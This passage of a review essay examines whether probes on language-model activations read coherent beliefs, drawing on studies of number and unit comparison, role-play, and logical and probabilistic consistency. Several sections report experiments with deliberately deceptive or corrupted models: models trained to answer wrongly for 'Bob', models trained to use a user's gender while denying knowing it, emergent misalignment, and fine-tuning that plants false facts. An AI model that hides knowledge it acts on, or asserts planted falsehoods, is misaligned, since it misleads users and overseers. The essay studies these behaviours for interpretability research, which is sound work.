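A second kind of probe was better at predicting which number was larger. It read the last token of the question, after the model had processed both numbers, and was 94% to 99% accurate across seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In four of them, it was much more accurate on close pairs than comparing the decoded sizes. Yuchi and colleagues infer that these models carry out the comparison internally. The models' own answers were only 50% to 70% accurate. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, apparently because the correct answer in the prompt's one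 example also came second.

The two probes need different consistency tests. The size probe's rankings are transitive by construction, but the comparison probe reads a new activation for every pair, so its rankings could contain cycles. It could also label the first number as larger in both "5.7 × 10² or 580" and "580 or 5.7 × 10²". Yuchi and colleagues report the comparison probe's accuracy but not how often its outputs contradict each other. Checking those outputs for cycles and comparing them with the order of the sizes decoded by the size probe would show whether the model's comparisons fit one scale.

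### Comparing quantities with units

Units make it harder to mistake a numeral for an amount, since 110 cm contains a larger numeral than 1.2 m but is a shorter length. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, calculated the correct answer for numerals r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes u₁ and u₂ from

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log u₁ − log u₂).

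For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithms of the numerals differ by 1.96 and those of the units by −2. The margin is the sum, −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the margin was large and made many mistakes when it was close to zero.

To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly each model favoured one answer. The table gives R² for one Qwen3 model on metric lengths. In the close comparisons, the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter one.

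| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a shared scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The figures for the correct margin are low in close comparisons partly because the margin hardly varies there. The high figure in the last row is more informative. When two lengths are close but their units differ, the larger numeral has the smaller unit. The model's errors were predictable because it gave consistent weights to the sizes of the numeral and the unit instead of converting exactly, which would have given the right answer.

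Interventions supported this account. Sasaki and colleagues replaced parts of an activation with the corresponding parts from other prompts. The answer changed as predicted more often when they replaced the parts matched to the differences in numerals and units than when they replaced the parts matched to the two converted lengths. Replacing the parts matched to converted lengths still had some effect, so the models probably represent those lengths to some extent. These results are compatible with Yuchi and colleagues' findings, since a model can encode the size of a bare number and still combine it badly with a unit.

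Some rules of thumb would fail a transitivity test and others would pass. Suppose a model picks the length with the larger unit unless the other length's numeral is more than 100 times as large. It then ranks 1 km above 50 m and 50 m above 500 cm, but it completes a cycle by ranking 500 cm above 1 km, because 500 is more than 100 times 1. A model that always picks the larger unit, and compares numerals only if the units match, ranks lengths transitively, even though it wrongly puts 1 m above 900 cm.

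### Agreement across notations, units and converse questions

The simpler model fails at substitution. It ranks 1 m above 900 cm but below 9 m, although 900 cm and 9 m are the same length. A belief about size should give the same comparisons however someone writes the amount. Substitution separates size from the numeral much better than transitivity does, because a code for digits or units would usually violate it.

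Notation is the easiest case to test, and the existing results are mixed. Yuchi and colleagues trained their nearly perfect probe on both ordinary and scientific notation. When they trained a probe on ordinary decimals and tested it on scientific notation, R² was only 0.56, and the reverse gave 0.34. Training on both notations can hide such a gap. If a model stored the two along perpendicular directions, a probe could read both by adding the directions together, even though neither direction carried information about the other notation. Testing a probe on a notation left out of its training is therefore fairer.

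A probe fitted to the positions of digits could fail on number words even if the model represents the same relations between the numbers in both formats. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the numbers from 1 to 9 as digits and as English words. The two formats occupied separate regions, but the numbers appeared in the same order within each. Comparing the distances between numbers within each format would test for shared relations without requiring the positions to match.

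The failure was clearer across units. Cacioli found that activations for the same amount in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than activations for different amounts in the same unit. Llama and Mistral also did no better than guessing when they compared durations or lengths, despite the logarithmic geometry. The comparisons mixed units, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at judging size. Cacioli planned but didn't run a single-unit version that could have separated these explanations.

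Converse questions check whether a model that calls 1.2 m larger than 110 cm also calls 110 cm smaller than 1.2 m. Sasaki and colleagues asked both kinds of question and found the same drop in accuracy near the boundary, though accuracy tended to be lower for "smaller". Average accuracy can't show whether a model's answers to the two questions agree. A model that always picks the first quantity would score about 50% on both questions, and it would contradict itself on every pair if both questions listed the quantities in the same order. Hu and colleagues also found a difference between "greater" and "smaller" in the activations of a mathematical Qwen model. Small numbers were easier to tell apart than large ones, as they are for people, in sentences about a "greater" number but not in sentences about a "smaller" one.

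Passing all these tests on numerals would show that a model has learned what "570" means, but the text already states that amount. Testing beliefs about the world requires quantities that the text leaves out, such as the populations of Lyon and Dijon. A probe that reads the model's belief about these populations should rank Lyon above Dijon and give the same result for "Lyon has more people than Dijon" and "Dijon has fewer people than Lyon." Its ranking should also match the order of the population figures that the model gives for each city, in digits or in words.

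## Comparing probes with what models say, choose and role-play

A probe might rank Lyon above Dijon while the model's answers put Dijon first. Researchers then have to decide which ranking, if either, reflects the model's belief. This is harder when the model is playing a character, because the probe could be reading the character's view, or just what the surrounding text makes likely. To separate these possibilities, researchers have trained models whose answers they know to be wrong.

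### Models trained to make mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". On addition questions, for example, when the prompt names Bob, the model should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it should accept 23 + 45 = 78 and reject 68. They trained a quirky model for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions, 96 in total.

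They then fitted linear probes on Alice's prompts only. The model's output is meant to match the truth there, so a probe could have learned to read either one. Bob's prompts separate the two. To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues calculated

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is how well a probe fitted to correct answers ranks true statements above false ones in Alice's prompts. The floor is how well a probe fitted to Bob's answers does this in Bob's prompts. The hardest test applied probes fitted on Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap between them. Without the change in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap.

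These results come from layers around the middle of the models. In later layers, some probes fitted in the same way tracked the answer the model was about to give instead of the truth.

For sums, the truth could be in the activations only because the model has to add the numbers correctly before it can change the first digit, as Bob does. But in another dataset, Bob's answer can be worked out without the truth. The question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and his answer depends only on whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". The best method still recovered 86% of the gap there, compared with 81% for addition, so the model had kept information about the right answer that it didn't need for Bob's. Light training may partly explain this. When Mallen and colleagues trained all of the models' weights instead of a small add-on, the share recovered by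 the best method fell from 76% to 69%.

Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when fitted on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted on all the questions, including Bob's. Its loss doesn't favor Alice's answers over Bob's. Its one advantage over supervised probes was that it rarely switched to reading the model's output.

A probe can find the truth in the quirky models while the model outputs something else. It is less clear that the model believes what the probe finds. If a model should use its beliefs, a reading that has no influence on Bob's answers is a weak candidate for a belief.

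### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used characters with a view of the world, unlike Bob, who has only a rule for making mistakes. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Since both groups are false today, a probe that reads only truth should score them alike, while one that reads the character's view should separate them.

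The researchers created the characters in four ways. In the first three, they described the character in a prompt, gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or fine-tuned it on 300 answers written in character. The fourth, Open Character Training, starts from a written account of the character's worldview, trains the model to prefer answers that fit that account, then trains the model on self-descriptions in the character's voice. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model express harmful views on many other subjects.

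The researchers fitted truth probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also tested behaviour by making the model assert a false claim and then telling it that many experts disagreed. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Training | Change in probe reading for the false claims | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
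|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned model answered questions about its identity in character 98.4% of the time, but when challenged it usually withdrew the character's false claims, often without leaving the role. A prompt produced the character just as reliably as fine-tuning. The probe's readings changed little with either method, so in these cases the probe was not simply tracking what the character would say.

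The rows are only roughly comparable. The probe figure for emergent misalignment comes from the two topics with the largest changes, denial of historical atrocities and praise for people responsible for them, while its behavioural figures cover 13 kinds of statement. The 0.12 figure for character training also appears in the study as a difference between two groups of statements at an earlier layer, so it may not be the same measure as the other two.

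Some of the study's results support the researchers' warning that their probes may track likelihood instead of belief. After fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs had an average reading of 0.43, which implies a reading of about 0.38 before the model had learned any character. That is already more than a third of the way from false to true. Llama may be unsure about some of these claims, but the probe may also respond to how plausible a claim sounds. Every method of creating characters also lowered the readings less for claims the character believed than for claims the character rejected. A probe that tracked likelihood would show the same pattern, since Darwin is more likely to assert claims he believed. But if the probe tracked only what was likely in context, a prompt that made the model speak as Darwin should have had a much larger effect.

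Open Character Training also changed the truth direction. The cosine between the original direction and a refitted one averaged 0.40, compared with 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. Both the original and refitted probes gave higher readings for the characters' false beliefs, but only the refitted probes gave lower readings for modern truths that the characters would have rejected. The model's answers agreed with the refitted probes, in that it denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that was only playing the character well would also deny such truths.

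The researchers suggest that role-play selects a character the model can already produce, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. They tested the fine-tuned characters with the character's prompt in place, so a higher probe reading could come from the role and disappear without the prompt. Repeating the measurements without the prompt would show how much of the change remains.

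### Teaching a model a false fact

A belief should also affect other beliefs. In a smaller experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on tens of thousands of synthetic documents that presented a false claim as fact. One claim was that cake batter should contain frozen butter, another was that a new dwarf planet had been discovered in 2024, and a third was that the results of calculations depend on where people do them. The researcher then applied a mass-mean probe to the claim, 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, their negations, and some unrelated statements. For example, discovering a planet makes it more likely that schools have updated their science curricula, but is unrelated to how long sloths can hold their breath.

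This tests more than static consistency, which a novel, a set of labels and the world can all have. If the probe tracks the world, its output should not change, because no planet was discovered. If it responds to familiar wording, its output should change for the claim but not for consequences that are absent from the documents. If it reads a belief that the training has changed, its output should change for both the claim and its consequences, but not for the statements about sloths.

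| False claim | Model | Claim | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen butter | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Frozen butter | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Calculations | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Calculations | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The readings for the false claims rose in all six cases, so the probe was not just tracking whether the claims were true. In the smaller model, the readings for the claims' consequences also changed every time, but so did the readings for unrelated statements. In the larger model, the readings for unrelated statements changed less, but the readings for consequences clearly changed only for the claim about calculations. Neither model reliably showed the full pattern, in which the readings change for a claim and its consequences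 but stay steady for unrelated statements.

The table also allows a stricter negation test. If readings obey the negation rule before and after training, any rise for a statement must equal the fall for its negation. For frozen butter in the smaller model, the statement's reading rose by 0.27, but its negation's fell by only 0.06. For calculations in the larger model, the average readings for the consequences and their negations summed to 0.98 before training, close to the required 1, but to 0.88 afterwards, so a test run only before training would have missed the problem.

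The experiment was small, and the synthetic documents may have mentioned some of the consequences, so familiar wording could explain part of the spread. Training on false claims also brought the readings for ordinary true and false statements closer together. In the larger model, the gap between their averages fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, but training on truthful mathematics also lowered it, to 0.75. A general drift of the readings towards the middle could therefore account for some of the smaller changes, but not for the rise from 0.48 to 0.75 in the smaller model's readings for the consequences of frozen butter.

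Schouten and colleagues tested the same kind of spread within one prompt by intervening on premises, whereas retraining tests it in what the model retains between prompts.

### What models say and what they choose

Researchers who compare a probe with behaviour also have to decide which behaviour to use. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. A probe that read the user's gender correctly would agree with those replies and contradict the denial. The most effective ways to expose the hidden facts involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model finish it.

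Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single belief could explain a model's statements and choices together. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked for three judgments of probability and 13 decisions. They assumed that all 16 answers depended on one hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For decisions, they used

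P(yes) = σ(α + β × log(z / (1 − z))),

where β is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Replacing z with two hidden numbers brought no detectable improvement.

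This approach can explain some answers that look incoherent. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 50% chance of kidney disease but refuses a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not, even though the bet would win half a point on average. The model may be cautious about all bets and accept this one only when its belief z is above 0.6, instead of the correct threshold of 1/3. Its statements and bets would then depend on the same belief, and anyone who knew z and the threshold could predict both. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models' thresholds often depended on whether a decision was framed as a bet, a cost or a required probability. The strongest model they examined in this way stayed close to the instructed thresholds.

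The explanation works less well for weak models than this example suggests. When Smolin and Wilder predicted answers in a framing or setting they had not used for fitting, accuracy stayed high for the most capable models but dropped considerably for the others. The method also covers only one event at a time, so it can show that a model's answers about a patient's kidney disease agree with one another, but not that the model's credences in the disease and in its absence sum to 1.

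Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the model, whose weights are the same in every conversation, or to the particular conversation, whose text varies. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked several times for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. So beliefs belong partly to the model and partly to the conversation. A probe reading taken before the model reasons can therefore differ from an answer given afterwards without either being wrong, and a fair comparison takes both after the same text.

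### How coherent current answers are

In tests from 2026, models' answers were often not perfectly coherent, so researchers can't assume that a good probe will be coherent.

For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each. One reformulation of "Is it true that cats are mammals?" was "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" In April 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but answered all five versions correctly for only 86.6% of them.

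| Model | Original questions correct | All five versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The last column mixes inconsistency with error. A model that denied in all five versions that cats are mammals would be consistent but would fail. If mistakes were independent, a model that got each version right 98.9% of the time would get all five right only about 95% of the time (0.989⁵). GPT-5.4 scored lower than that because some of the reformulations were harder, especially those with stacked negations. When Gu and Chen turned on extended reasoning, the share of nested-negation questions with all five versions correct rose from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", the share fell from 92% to 20% because the model kept answering that the matter could not be determined,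 which is an error but does not always contradict its other answers.

Tests of probabilities avoid this problem because they don't depend on the right answer. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) had two models classify 160 short texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels. The models were Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B. The paper asked each model for the probability that a given label applied and, separately, the probability that it did not. For Qwen, it used both the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer and a probability that Qwen stated in writing.

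| Readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average of the sum minus 1 | "No" to both, of 480 pairs | "Yes" to both, of 480 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 | 47 |

The two readouts of Qwen err in opposite directions, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how researchers obtain the probabilities. Jev's smaller errors add up over more labels, and its probabilities for all three labels sum to 1.14 on average. Li and colleagues also point out that a system could pass all their tests by always giving 1/3 to each label and 2/3 to its negation, regardless of the text. They cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to almost exactly 1, so the failures in the table don't extend to every model.

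*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested whole sets of forecasts. It asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock and calculated the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee for each dollar of bets. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to either of the two, although the first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A bookmaker who buys a third of a ticket on each separate event and sells a third of a ticket on the combined one makes (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents, whatever happens. The same number measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent, because raising the two lower probabilities and cutting the highest by 0.011 each would make them add up.

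The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately. But irrelevant remarks, including a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model may have coherent beliefs that its answers to separate questions don't reflect, or it may adjust its answers to fit one another when it gives them together.

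When models answer linked questions about space, inconsistency can accompany error. *Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models explore photographs of real rooms and then answer questions about them. Some pairs of questions asked about the same object from opposite viewpoints. If the sink is on the left of someone standing at the stool and facing the oven, it must be on the right of someone standing at the oven and facing the stool. The table shows how often models broke this rule after exploring on their own and after seeing the views along an ideal route.

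| Model | Own exploration | Ideal route |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.7% | 26.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a symptom of error, because no model broke a rule when all the answers involved were correct. But correct answers can't contradict one another, so that result was guaranteed. The results on the ideal route are better evidence, because Opus and Sol made far fewer mistakes about direction there and also contradicted themselves less often. Terra is an exception, perhaps because it declined many questions after exploring by itself, and pairs with a declined question didn't count.

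Errors can also be consistent with one another. Nearly all the models in this test underestimated distances, but the leading commercial ones almost never contradicted their own estimates when they compared two distances. Underestimating every distance by the same proportion leaves the comparisons unchanged. As with the stock forecasts, the models also gave all their answers in one reply, which makes it easier to keep them consistent.

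### A coherent probe on an incoherent model

Suppose a probe on Qwen was always right and always gave a label and its negation probabilities that summed to 1, while the model itself answered "no" to both in 196 of 480 pairs. The probe's coherence would not show that the model had coherent beliefs. The labels used to fit the probe are logically consistent because they record facts about the world, so any probe that reproduces them accurately will be coherent too. The researcher may have turned the model's activations into correct answers that the model itself never reaches.

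Researchers can test whether a probe's readings predict the model's answers among statements with the same truth value. For example, a model might accept 30 of 100 false statements. If the probe's readings average 0.05 for both the accepted and the rejected statements, the probe tracks the truth of the statements but doesn't predict the model's answers. If they average 0.40 for the accepted statements and 0.05 for the others, the probe has information about the model's mistakes that the truth labels could not have supplied.

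The role-play experiment included a version of this test. Every claim the characters believed was false, but the fine-tuned models defended some claims more than others. They defended about 7% of claims whose probe readings were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. A claim's plausibility could raise both its reading and the model's willingness to defend it, but the relation remained when the researchers replaced each reading with how far training had moved it. The correlation was only 0.21, so this is modest evidence that the probe reads something about the model and not just about the world.

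Someone who trusts the coherent probe could reply that the model's beliefs are coherent and its answers distort them. A wrong answer to a question with two negations hardly shows that GPT-5.4 doubts that cats are mammals. Answers can also be poor measurements of whatever underlies them, as shown by the opposite errors of Qwen's two readouts and the shifted betting thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's weaker models.

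However, the distortion can't just be a fixed shift in Qwen's answers about negations, which researchers should be able to correct. Qwen's written probabilities for a statement and its negation miss a sum of 1 by 0.122 on average, but the average excess is only 0.054, so the errors vary in size and often in direction. A more complicated distortion could still produce them, but the more freely it can vary, the less the answers support any particular underlying belief. There may also be no single belief to recover, as in the current-year experiment, where edits that changed a model's choice of tense left its stated year unchanged.

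Researchers could test the reply by asking for the same stock forecasts with and without the remark about the phone battery, and applying a probe just before the model answers. If the reply is right, the readings will stay coherent and hardly move while the answers change. To rule out a probe that tracks only facts about the world, researchers would also need to check that the readings predict the model's forecasts when those forecasts turn out to be wrong. If the remark instead makes the readings as incoherent as the answers, the distortion begins before the model puts its forecast into words.
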